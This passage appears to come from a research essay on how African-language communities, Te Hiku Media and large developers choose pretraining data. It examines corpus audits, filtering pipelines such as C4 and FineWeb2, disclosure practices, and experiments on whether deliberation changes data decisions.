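Fon's score halved on the COVID-19 survey and Igbo's fell by two thirds. The Dendi model had looked mediocre on JW300, the religious test, but almost everything it wrote about COVID-19 had to be corrected. Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the JW300 score overestimated quality for every language except Yoruba, and that the amount of training data better predicted how a model would do on new subjects.

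The columns are not directly comparable. A corrected translation starts from the model's own words and keeps whatever is acceptable, so it should usually match the output better than an independent translation would. If anything, the drops for Fon and Igbo therefore understate how much worse the model did on health than on religion. Yoruba's jump from 38.62 to 85.92 shows that the corrector left most of the survey alone, making about nine edits per hundred words, compared with 92 for Fon. The jump is not evidence that the model was better at health than at religion, because correction alone could raise the score. The smaller rises for Shona and Swahili may also just be an effect of the method.

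The contrast between Igbo and Yoruba is harder to explain, because the two models had almost the same amount of training data and similar JW300 scores. Nekoto and colleagues suggest dialects as the reason, since Igbo has many, the training text mixed them, and the person correcting the output had to settle on one. But the Igbo model scored 33.74 on the TED talks, where the dialects were presumably just as mixed. Medical vocabulary or a stricter corrector could account for some of the difference. The two people who corrected the Hausa survey arrived at nearly the same overall score, but they agreed only moderately on which sentences were bad (a correlation of 0.56). With 39 sentences and so few correctors, none of these numbers is precise.

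The evaluation also involved more discussion than the choice of languages had. Volunteers often asked family or friends which translation was most correct. They had to discuss whether to borrow foreign words for terms such as "data", and they checked what writers in their language did on news websites. Some of what they learned could improve later models, since corrected sentences can serve as training data. Within the study, however, it changed only people's view of the models.

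The benchmark scores give some idea of what better text might have done. A model for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, scored 4.02 when trained on JW300 and 14.88 when the contributor added other sources. For Xitsonga, a southern African language, a model trained on a South African government corpus scored 13.54, compared with 4.44 for JW300. But for Afrikaans, JW300 did far better than the government corpus, 45.48 to 19.56. The comparisons are not controlled, because contributors submitted their models separately and may have used different settings.

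### Later datasets and the African Languages Hub

Masakhane's later datasets moved away from religious text, and the division of labor became more settled than in 2020. In *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, Adelani (2022) describes working with the community on MasakhaNER, a dataset for finding names of people, places and organizations in text, which grew from 10 languages to 21. A companion project translated news into and out of 21 languages. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in poorer countries, supported both projects, and a coordinator for each language supervised the work. Adelani also lists MasakhaPOS, a 2023 dataset that labels parts of speech in 20 African languages.

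These datasets are small because human labeling is expensive. Adelani aimed for about 2,000 sentences per language for names and 2,000 to 5,000 for translation. Five thousand sentences come to less than 1 MB, around a hundredth of the Yoruba text in ROOTS, and would have little effect in a pretraining corpus. The datasets can have more influence when used to adapt a finished model, or as tests if a developer uses test scores to set its data mix, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3. Masakhane members also joined Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues in auditing web-crawled corpora built by others.

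Text in African languages is still very scarce. These languages make up 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), Data Science for Social Impact's account of building a new corpus and model.

Since then the work has also attracted much more money. The Masakhane Research Foundation now anchors the African Languages Hub, which has paid staff and plans to build datasets and models for more than 50 languages, as Masakhane's page on the Hub describes. In January 2026 the Hub invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) names the funders as Google.org, the Gates Foundation, and the British and Canadian development agencies FCDO and IDRC. ITWeb Africa's *Masakhane initiative to tackle Africa's digital language gap* reports that the call included voice recordings in 18 languages,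 with attention to gender balance, and was open to organizations based or present in Africa.

A second program, LINGUA Africa, offers grants of up to $250,000 with money from the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org. It drew more than 800 applications, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants*. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) adds that 85% of the applications came from Africa and that the Hub chose 26. Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026) reports that the winning projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages.

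Grant funding changes who chooses the data. In 2020 a member with an internet connection could decide to train a model for Dendi and do it that week. Members can still do that, but recording hundreds of hours of speech takes money, and only about 3% of applicants to LINGUA Africa received any. The funders and the Hub decide what kinds of project to pay for, and the successful applicants make the detailed choices about sources and speakers. The grants will probably produce far more data than volunteers could have, while leaving ordinary members a smaller share of the decisions.

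The Hub tries to spread good practice beyond its grantees. Masakhane's open guide to making datasets has templates for consent, licensing and governance, and is available in languages including Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

### Who benefits from the data

Two of the values on Masakhane's website are difficult to combine. One is that Africans should "retain ultimate ownership" of data about their communities and know how others use it. The other is that researchers should publish their data so that others can build on it, but publishing data exposes it to the exploitation that participants from Africa and South-East Asia warned of at BigScience.

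African legal scholars have tried to resolve this with a new tiered license, which can set different terms for different users. Koros and Ogonjo (2025), in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, object that ordinary open licenses treat all users of African datasets alike. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, develop the argument using cases from Masakhane. According to The Living Library's summary, standard licenses may reinforce exclusion and let outsiders extract value from data that communities preserved under difficult conditions.

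Researchers at three African centers for law and data science drafted the license with people who make African datasets. According to CIPIT's *NOODL*, the license's official page, Maseno University in Kenya applied it in 2025 to datasets in Dholuo, the language listed as Luo in the translation study. If developers respect its terms, a license of this kind can change which models are trained on a dataset, though not what the dataset contains.

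The Hub faces a similar problem. In Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, the Hub sets a rule that data may be used only for the purposes people consented to, and says that communities should share in the benefits and have a say in how others use the results. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* describes a program to build open language resources, but a limit on purpose is hard to enforce after thousands of people have downloaded a file.

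Chenai Chair, who leads the Hub, is skeptical of the sudden interest in African languages. In an interview for AI Now Institute's *Linguistic Diversity* (2026), she recalls that people laughed at the idea a few years ago and suggests that companies now see a market. She advises people to "follow the money". She worries that the people who supply the data won't build the technology, that states and companies will use it for surveillance, and that favoring some languages will inflame political tensions. Some of this criticism could apply to the Hub's own backers, which include Microsoft and Google's philanthropic arm. Chair wants to involve more African businesses, governments, linguists and speakers in the work rather than turn companies away.

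Chair also describes communities that don't want their language digitized at all. Younger people may see recordings as a way to connect with their family, while elders refuse because they regard the language as private. She thinks collectors have to accept a refusal, but she doesn't claim to know who is entitled to give permission on behalf of a language. Deliberation could matter more here than in any choice between sources, because it determines whether the corpus contains the language.

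### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

A refusal only works if developers honor it. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that Indigenous technology experts objected to the lack of consent.

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, took a different approach to the same language. The broadcaster belongs collectively to five Māori tribes, according to RNZ. Its staff first explained the project to elders and recorded them, then ran a public campaign in which more than 2,500 people signed up to read phrases aloud. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that the campaign produced over 300 hours of speech in 10 days.

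People contribute on the understanding that Te Hiku Media acts as guardian of the recordings. The license for its pronunciation app lets Te Hiku use recordings to improve its own speech models, but only for purposes consistent with Māori customs and the revival of the language. Developers who connect to Te Hiku's software may not use it for surveillance or tracking, or to build their own Māori corpora (Kukutai, 2024).

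*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word error rate of the broadcaster's speech recognition fell from 27% to 10%. This rate is roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words per hundred spoken. Over the same period, the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, but the team also switched to a newer type of model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone.

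The model tended to drop text when a second person started speaking, and the team fixed this partly by joining recordings of different speakers to make new training examples. The new version had a lower error rate, but when two or three language specialists read its transcripts, they found it had become worse at the local dialect. Native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h" but use the standard spelling. Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one sometimes transcribed *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

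The specialists and the three or four engineers met to discuss the results, and the team held back the release. They would not accept a model that misrepresented how the five tribes speak, even if it scored better. The model had also begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two words that can open a sentence, but the team was willing to fix that later because the sentence was grammatical with either word.

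The team suspected that 930 hours of English, added to make the model bilingual, had trained it to write "h" wherever that sound occurred. The team then added about 90 hours of Māori recordings with many regional accents, and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further.

Here a discussion changed a decision, which changed the training data, and the model's behavior then changed as intended. A developer who looked only at the error rate would have released the earlier version. But the team made two additions at once, so either alone might have been enough, and it doesn't report how often the spelling error occurred. The people in the meeting were also colleagues at one organization, and a single Māori-speaking tester with the power to block a release might have achieved the same result without a discussion.

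Te Hiku's choice of test had a broader influence. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that the main aim was to restore the sound of native speakers, so they built a benchmark whose most important part uses four speakers born before 1930. As the model improved on that part, it got slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech, a loss they accepted. The model also got steadily worse on FLEURS, a standard multilingual test. They give good reasons to distrust the Māori section of FLEURS, which has many grammatical errors and only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation. Still, a developer relying on FLEURS would have concluded that the same changes made the model worse.

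Outsiders can't check the scores on Te Hiku's benchmark, because the organization keeps it private to protect the community's control over its language. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark favors the dialect of the far north, so Māori speakers from other regions might have chosen a different model.

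## How developers choose data without public deliberation

Te Hiku Media's specialists could read a model's transcripts and hold back a release over one spelling error. A developer with billions of web pages in hundreds of languages can't check text that way. Its staff instead write rules, run them as programs, and train small models to see whether the rules helped. Outsiders seldom have a say in these choices. Some of the best evidence of this approach's weaknesses comes from people who examined a corpus after its release.

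### C4 and its blocklist

C4, the corpus behind Google's T5 models, comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes its main filters. One kept only pages rated at least 99% likely to be English. Others dropped lines that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark, and pages with fewer than five sentences. Another then removed every page that contained any word on a public blocklist of obscene terms.

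Without the blocklist, the filters would have cut 1.4 trillion tokens of English to 198 billion. The blocklist removed another 42 billion, which was 21% of the remaining tokens but under 8% of the pages, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the pages left averaged about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the rule probably removed long documents of every kind at a higher rate than short ones.

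The people who compiled the list wanted to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. "Sex" may be a bad search suggestion, but a page about sexual health can be good training text. Google's researchers reused the list to filter a language model's training data, so they applied a decision about search suggestions to a different purpose.

To see what the blocklist had removed, Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also tested mentions of different identities and found that the blocklist was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample of removed pages that they read themselves, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive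 or non-sexual.

They also estimated the dialect of each page. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are rough because they come from a statistical model of tweets and US census data. The model may mislabel informal pages as minority dialect, and informal pages contain more swearing. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of a sevenfold difference.

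Even without the blocklist, C4 would not have been representative. Pages in African American English make up 0.07% of the corpus, and restoring all the removed ones would raise that to about 0.11%. Most of the shortage must come from an earlier step, such as the crawl or the other filters, or from the dialect model's failure to recognize the dialect on web pages. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all, whereas BigScience only narrowed its word lists.

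Developers can choose sources by hand without a public process. The Pile, an 800 GB corpus from 2020, took only some of its text from Common Crawl. Its developers chose the other sources themselves, reusing some existing datasets and building new ones from collections such as PubMed Central and Stack Exchange.

### The audit of multilingual corpora

C4's developers could read the language they were filtering, but when a corpus covers a hundred languages, nobody on the team can read most of the text. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited such corpora to test the effects. Many of the researchers belonged to Masakhane, and others worked at Google, which had built one of the audited corpora.

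"Quality at a Glance" examined five public corpora. OSCAR and mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, contain ordinary text, while CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix contain sentences paired with translations. For each language selected, volunteers marked up to 100 random lines as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, in the paired corpora, wrongly translated. Together, the 51 volunteers knew roughly 70 languages, and they used dictionaries and web searches for the rest.

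| Corpus | Languages audited | Correct lines, every language counted equally | Correct lines, languages weighted by size | Languages with under half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

Of the 205 language samples, 87 were less than half correct and 15 had no correct lines. Much of the text labeled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. In JW300, which Masakhane's newcomers used for translation, 48 sections labeled as sign languages contained mostly English or Spanish text.

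The two percentage columns differ because languages with few lines hardly affect the total. If a corpus has 990 good English lines and 10 lines of garbage labeled Lingala, it is 99% correct by line but only 50% correct by language. A developer who checks a random sample of lines will see almost nothing wrong.

These rates apply only to the audited languages, not to the corpora as a whole, because Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately included the smallest languages. One volunteer rated each line. On a sample of CCAligned, people who didn't know the language agreed with people who did on 79% of lines when asked only whether a line was correct. The instructions told raters to be forgiving, so the true quality could well be lower than the table shows.

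A better language identifier only partly solved the problem. When the team ran it over the worst parts of CCAligned, the median share of text in the right languages rose from 14% to 44%, but the filtering also removed more than three quarters of the good text.

The audit gives more support to involving people who can read the text than to having them deliberate. Raters took between two minutes and two hours to check 100 lines, and Kreutzer and colleagues stress that even someone who doesn't know a language can spot serious faults. One person glancing at the Hawaiian section of mC4 could have caught the error without any discussion.

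### How FineWeb2 filters a thousand languages

FineWeb2, which Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL released in 2025, is the best-documented attempt to do this job automatically. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) describes IBM search models trained on FineWeb2 text in more than 1,800 languages.

Common Crawl makes the first choice by deciding which web pages to visit. Its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* reports 2.2 billion pages from a single two-week crawl. The pipeline described in *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) starts from 96 such crawls, removes adult sites by their web address, and extracts the text from each remaining page.

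Next, a program identifies the language of each page. It can only assign languages on its list, so a page in any other language is either discarded or mislabeled. Penedo and colleagues compared a common program that covers 176 languages with a newer one, GlotLID, that covers 1,880. GlotLID led to better models in languages with plenty of text and slightly worse ones in languages with little, but they chose it because it covered so many more languages. Readers could disagree with that choice, because speakers of a language already on the shorter list, such as Swahili, gain nothing from the longer one and may get a slightly worse model.

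The program also gives each page a confidence score, and the pipeline calculates a separate cutoff for every language:

cutoff = median score − standard deviation, but at least 0.3 and at most 0.9

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. If a language's scores have a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a page needs a score of at least 0.85 to be kept. If the median is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, subtracting gives 0.2, so the minimum cutoff of 0.3 applies instead. Penedo and colleagues arrived at this formula by training models on text selected with different cutoffs. For Swahili, the best cutoff was around 0.3, which removed almost 65% of the pages.

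The pipeline then groups near-identical pages, keeps one from each group, and applies quality filters like those BigScience used. BigScience had asked native speakers to set the filters' thresholds. Penedo and colleagues instead tried several automatic methods, including reusing the English thresholds unchanged, and trained 207 models to compare them. The English thresholds weren't the best for any of the three groups of filters. This supports BigScience's view that a threshold for English can be wrong for other languages, but it also shows that a program can adapt thresholds without a speaker's help. Nobody seems to have compared the program's thresholds with a speaker's.

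The pipeline also addresses the problem that Kreutzer and colleagues found. More than 90% of the text labeled as a small language can actually be in a larger, related language, so the pipeline looks for words that are common in the small language and rare in others. About a third of the languages needed this step. Finally, the pipeline repeats some pages up to ten times, favoring those whose groups of duplicates did best in the quality filters.

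Some outsiders took part. Penedo and colleagues thank native speakers who inspected data in their own languages and sent comments, as well as volunteers on a related labeling project. But the paper describes no discussion in which the speakers shared in decisions.

### What counts as good text

After filtering, developers must still decide how much of each kind of text to use. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open project Marin does this. The team gathered 152 public datasets with 25 trillion tokens, removed duplicates, and deleted documents that contained passages from its tests. One program sorted the remaining documents into 40 topics and another gave each document one of five quality grades, which made 200 buckets.

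The team then set each bucket's weight using the test scores of just over 1,000 small models trained on different mixtures of the buckets. The Allen Institute for AI used a similar method for Olmo 3. Nobody has to argue that medicine deserves more space than poetry, but if no test measures knowledge of poetry, the scores give developers no direct reason to keep any.

A theoretical result supports focusing on the choice of tests. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes curation that improves a model's final result from curation that only reaches the same result with less data. It shows that no selection method can improve the final result if the uncurated data already matches the goal. How much curation can achieve therefore depends on the gap between the data and the goal, and the paper suggests that developers put more work into choosing the examples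 that define the goal.

Quality grades also depend on someone's definition of quality. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) describes a method in which a language model follows a written description of useful training text and either extracts such text from a page or rejects the page. From the same crawl, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as the earlier DCLM corpus, and models trained on the result predicted text better. Some of the extra text came from better extraction, but the comparison suggests how much can depend on what a developer considers useful.

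A group of non-programmers could also debate and amend a description in ordinary language, which they could hardly do with a classifier's internal numbers. The resulting corpus still wouldn't match their text exactly. To process the whole web with less computation, Liang replaced the language model with faster programs that made the same decision 94.6% of the time. At that rate, the decisions would differ on about 119 million pages in a crawl of 2.2 billion.

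### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers have covered far more languages than ROOTS, which has 46 human languages. Google's MADLAD-400 has about 400, and Apertus, an open model from Swiss public institutions, trained on more than 1,000. FineWeb2 has 1,868 combinations of language and script. Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* page lists a slightly lower number of languages, 1,811, probably because some appear in more than one script. MADLAD-400, Apertus and FineWeb2 did not require three committed speakers to meet before a language could be added.

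Most of FineWeb2's entries are tiny, though. Only 1,226 have more than 100 documents, and 203 have at least 10,000. In 70% of the entries, over half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on such text might learn a language's grammar from scripture but not its words for "bus" or "bank loan". Still, even the 203 larger entries cover more than four times as many languages as ROOTS, including Russian, German and Japanese, which BigScience left out.

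A shorter list doesn't guarantee clean text either. HPLT 3.0, a corpus from a European academic consortium, covers almost 200 languages and has 13 trillion tokens outside English, compared with 4.9 trillion in FineWeb2. Fluent speakers checked samples in 23 languages for *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025). In most of these languages, fewer than 4% of documents were in the wrong language, but the Bosnian sample was mostly Serbian, with an estimated 66–75% of documents mislabeled. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that exact duplicates made up 17.3% of the supposedly clean Somali text in the previous version of HPLT.

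*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset* (2025), which introduced HPLT's previous version, names ROOTS as an example of human audit and curation and calls the approach "difficult to scale". This is a reasonable objection to discussing every source, but a weaker one to checking samples. A pipeline can process each new crawl quickly and with few changes, while a community has to find volunteers again. But at two hours per language, the slowest rate in the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, inspecting 100 lines from every entry in FineWeb2 would take about 3,700 hours, or two years of one person's work, though finding readers for all those languages would be harder than paying them.

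Developers can also measure the effects of their choices. Penedo and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed in a single step, so they know that each of their main steps helped on average. BigScience, by contrast, made its most distinctive data decisions without training a model to test any of them. For predicting which filter will raise a test score, an experiment is usually better evidence than a discussion.

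That advantage is limited to what the tests measure. Penedo and colleagues experimented mainly on nine languages and kept 84 of 197 candidate tests, choosing those that gave a stable signal early in training. They acknowledge that the tests don't measure bias or diversity and weren't chosen for cultural fit. Test scores can also be misleading. According to Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, a 2026 paper by Nathan Godey and colleagues found that neural quality filters increase contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. A filter could therefore score well partly because the training data included test answers.

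Some questions about data have no obvious test. When two people checked Czech documents for HPLT, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other marked 1%. More computing power wouldn't settle which of them was right. They could have agreed on a definition by talking, but a project leader could also have given them one.

### What developers disclose

To compare ROOTS with a company's corpus, a researcher needs to know at least which languages and sources the company used. *What Carries Forward?* shows that this information is rarely available. It scores 41 model releases on 24 points about pretraining, using documentation available up to late August 2026. The 27 releases that offered little beyond the model itself averaged 5.2 points, and the 14 that also shared substantial code and data, or enough information to reproduce them, averaged 16.1.

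Only two of the 41 adequately described how their data divided among languages, and three did so for subjects. The standard is strict and gives no credit for a partial account. Open projects can also fail a point that outsiders could work out from the published data, but outsiders can't do this for most of the other 27.

Developers often disclose less about newer releases than about older ones. Across 24 comparisons between successive releases, the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six. DeepSeek's fell from 6 points to 3. Meta named the sources of the training data for its first Llama model and gave the share of each, so critics could object to a particular source. Its later reports offer only broader descriptions or categories. The Llama 3.1 report gives more detail about how Meta processed the text but less about where it came from.

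The scores leave out the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and outsiders seem to know even less about their data. Hall (2026) writes in *There is no posttraining data commons* that the large companies have "seemingly moved on" to their own web crawlers, while open models still rely on Common Crawl. If so, a researcher can't assume that a company started from the same pages as FineWeb2, let alone estimate what its filters removed.

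A few developers publish everything. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announcement says the European consortium released the model with its training data, code and logs. Anyone with something like the 1,024 processors that OpenEuroLLM used could remove one source from that corpus and retrain the model.

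## Whether discussion itself changes the decision

Retraining a model without one of its sources would show how that source affects the model's behavior, but not whether a discussion would have led anyone to remove it. A community's corpus can differ from a company's because of deliberation, but also because different people chose the text or because they had more time or money.

Suppose a company's engineers spend a week looking for Yoruba text and find 10 good pages, while fifty Yoruba speakers spend a month on it, hold regular meetings and find 30. The meetings may explain only part of the difference, because the speakers also knew the language and had more time. If, without meetings, the same speakers would have found 22 pages in a week and 28 in a month, then 12 of the 20 extra pages are due to who did the work, six to the additional time and two to the meetings.

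In building ROOTS, BigScience changed who chose the data, how much time they had, and how much they discussed their choices. Akiki and colleagues describe how its organizers contacted grassroots groups, advocacy organizations, national libraries and universities while the project's goals were still open, which brought in people an ordinary developer would not have employed. These people had many months to work on the corpus and made decisions by consensus. No similar group chose text for the project without discussion, so the effects of the three changes can't be separated. Masakhane's translation study mainly changed who decided, since members picked their own languages with little debate, but no outside team worked on the same languages for comparison.

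### Different people without discussion

A recent survey suggests that a decision about training data can depend heavily on who makes it. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among practitioners, 31% were in favor, compared with 4% of the public. The respondents didn't discuss the question, so deliberation can't explain the gap. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, not by random sampling.

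Most people in both groups were opposed, though (64% of practitioners and 90% of the public), so a majority vote would have given the same answer in either group. Replacing the people who decide changes the corpus only if their opinions lead to a different decision, which depends partly on the voting rule. Under a consensus rule like BigScience's, a minority of 31% could have had much more influence.

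### Annotators who label alone and then discuss

To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers can have people decide alone, discuss, and decide again. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, did this with paid online workers who labeled short texts. One task was to judge whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and the other was to judge whether a sentence expressed that a person had lived or died in a place. Official guidelines define what counts as expressing this relation between a person and a place.

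Each worker first labeled 10 texts alone. The software then put workers into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They explained their choices in a text chat, returned an hour later for a second round, and then relabeled the texts alone. They could also mark a case as irresolvable rather than pretend to agree.

The experiment assigned 316 workers to discussion. Another 26 saw how others had labeled the texts but couldn't discuss them, and 24 reconsidered their own answers. On the sentences with a known correct answer, only the workers who discussed them became significantly more accurate. This is direct evidence that discussion can improve labels more than a second look or seeing other people's labels does. However, the two comparison groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in either.

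The average effect of discussion also seems to have been small. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) reanalyzed the same data and found that workers reversed 9.3% of their labels. Accuracy on 21 of the sentences rose from 47.2% to 48.9%, a gain of 17 correct labels out of 1,003. This count includes some texts that nobody needed to discuss, which lowers the average.

The workers' first labels were less accurate than coin tosses, mostly because people inferred facts that weren't in the sentence. For example, many might infer that a man who died "in his home in London" had lived in London, regardless of the guidelines. If most members of a group share a mistake like this, discussion may not correct it.

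Other tasks leave more room for improvement. In *Cicero* (2018), workers were trained to argue over several turns, and their individual accuracy on a word-association game rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. A good explanation can settle a question in such a game because the question has a right answer, but many choices about training data are less clear-cut. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups were less likely to resolve a case when members blamed the disagreement on vague definitions, contradictory evidence or personal taste. A debate over how much religious text belongs in a Yoruba corpus would probably involve all three.

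People can also change their minds without a group. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, 133 people labeled one review and one sentence each, then explained their reasoning to a language model that questioned them. They reversed 15% of their labels. On the 21 sentences, correct labels rose from 38 to 46 out of 71, a much larger improvement than in the human groups. But the study compared its participants with the workers from 2018 and had no group that reconsidered without the chatbot. The chatbot might also have steered people toward the stricter reading of the guidelines. Across both tasks, the share of labels people felt very sure about rose from 58% to 85%, so their confidence may have grown more than their accuracy.

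*Beyond argumentation* made a better comparison by testing discussion against written reflection. In two experiments with 5,000 participants, people discussed US political issues with an AI system that asked them for supporting arguments. On a gun regulation related to mental health, the discussion moderated extreme positions more than writing down one's reflections did. A developer who wanted more considered decisions might therefore get some of the benefit of deliberation without organizing a group, by having each person defend their choices.

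### The Habermas Machine

Deciding what a corpus should contain is more like answering a political question than like labeling sentences, which is a narrow task. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator on political questions in the UK. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

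Participants worked in groups of about five. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose which statements to show the group, and participants ranked them. They then privately criticized the winning statement, and the system wrote revised versions for them to rank.

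Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Across three sets of groups, agreement rose by an average of about eight points. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one such change in every five groups. In the first set, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

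In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but received no group statements. Their agreement did not change, so learning what others thought was not enough on its own. Participants in the main experiment never spoke to each other either, so the result is stronger evidence for a process of mediated statements and criticism than for conversation. The AI may not have been essential, since agreement also seemed to rise in rounds where the group preferred a human mediator's statement.

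A change in opinion doesn't always change the decision. Tessler and colleagues also held an online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, which would not have changed the result of a majority vote. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, which could have changed the result. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no comparison group, so other causes, such as news during those weeks, could have contributed to these changes.

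*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that statements people rank highly don't prove that deliberation succeeded, because deliberation is meant to improve what people know and how they reason. This is a fair criticism of using agreement to measure quality, since a group could unanimously decide to fill a corpus with bad translations. But for the narrower question of whether deliberation changes decisions, agreement and changes of mind are the right measures, and both measures shifted.

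### From labels to pretraining text

None of the experiments found so far concerns pretraining text. The closest match is a study of labels for training data, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), in which annotators classified hostile language about autistic people. They initially wanted separate labels for anti-autistic speech and ableist speech (prejudiced against disabled people in general), but often disagreed about the boundary between the two. Through group discussions, they came to understand each other's reasoning better and proposed a simpler set of labels. The discussions seem to have changed the categories a model would learn, although the annotators might have proposed the same labels after practice at the task alone.

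A change to a rule can affect far more data than the participants could discuss. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of two or three people discussed cases on which annotators disagreed and wrote new guidelines for later annotators, five for judging toxic comments and six for judging how similar two words are. When BigScience's speakers set filter thresholds, a few people's choice similarly applied to every page in their language. Changing a single threshold could remove millions of pages from a web-scale corpus, whereas a discussion that changes 9% of individual labels would hardly affect it.

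Two papers also call for deliberation over training text itself. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected people would hear from different stakeholders and decide whether, and on what conditions, developers could use a population's data to train generative AI. Zaghouani recommends that communities help select the kinds of text in political datasets, define the labels and check difficult cases. Neither paper tests whether deliberation would lead to different data than a developer's own choice or an ordinary survey would.

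### Objections to participatory AI

Many critics of participatory AI doubt that outsiders influence the result. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing", in which an organization gains legitimacy from involving people without giving them any power. This could happen with training data if a developer invited comments on its sources after fixing the mix. BigScience's participants had power over languages and filters, but not over the deadline or the decision to build a large model.

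The US kidney transplant system shows that public involvement can change an algorithm. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, patients and other members of the public objected to the old method of allocating organs, and many rounds of consultation led to a new formula with ten variables. The process took 20 years, which few developers would accept. A developer could publish its intended mix for a training corpus before consulting outsiders, then report which of their recommendations it adopted. If it adopted only those that matched its plans, critics would be right that the discussion had not changed the decision. Adopting an expensive recommendation that it had opposed would be good evidence against them.

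Critics also argue that volunteers and experts are a poor substitute for the public. The gap between practitioners and the public in Loakman and Lin's survey supports this concern, and BigScience's contributors were mainly researchers. How much the concern matters depends on the decision. Checking whether a filter deletes good Bengali pages requires people who read Bengali, so a random sample of the world's population would do it badly. Deciding whether developers may use people's writing without asking is different, because expertise doesn't give anyone the right to consent for others.

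Choosing participants by lot, as Kyi and colleagues suggest, would make a group more representative, but people could still decline. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation when AI performed the facilitator's tasks, so a mediator like the Habermas Machine could reintroduce some self-selection. Giving the same decisions to a randomly drawn panel and to volunteers would show how much self-selection affects the choices. If both groups chose the same sources and rules, the volunteers' unusual backgrounds wouldn't have mattered for that corpus.

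Even a representative group may end up following its most forceful members, though the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, groups that began split two to one settled on the majority's view only about half the time, so the minority didn't simply give in. But groups were more likely to resolve a case, and to resolve it correctly, when one member wrote much more than another. Unequal participation may have helped because the talkative members had noticed something the others missed.

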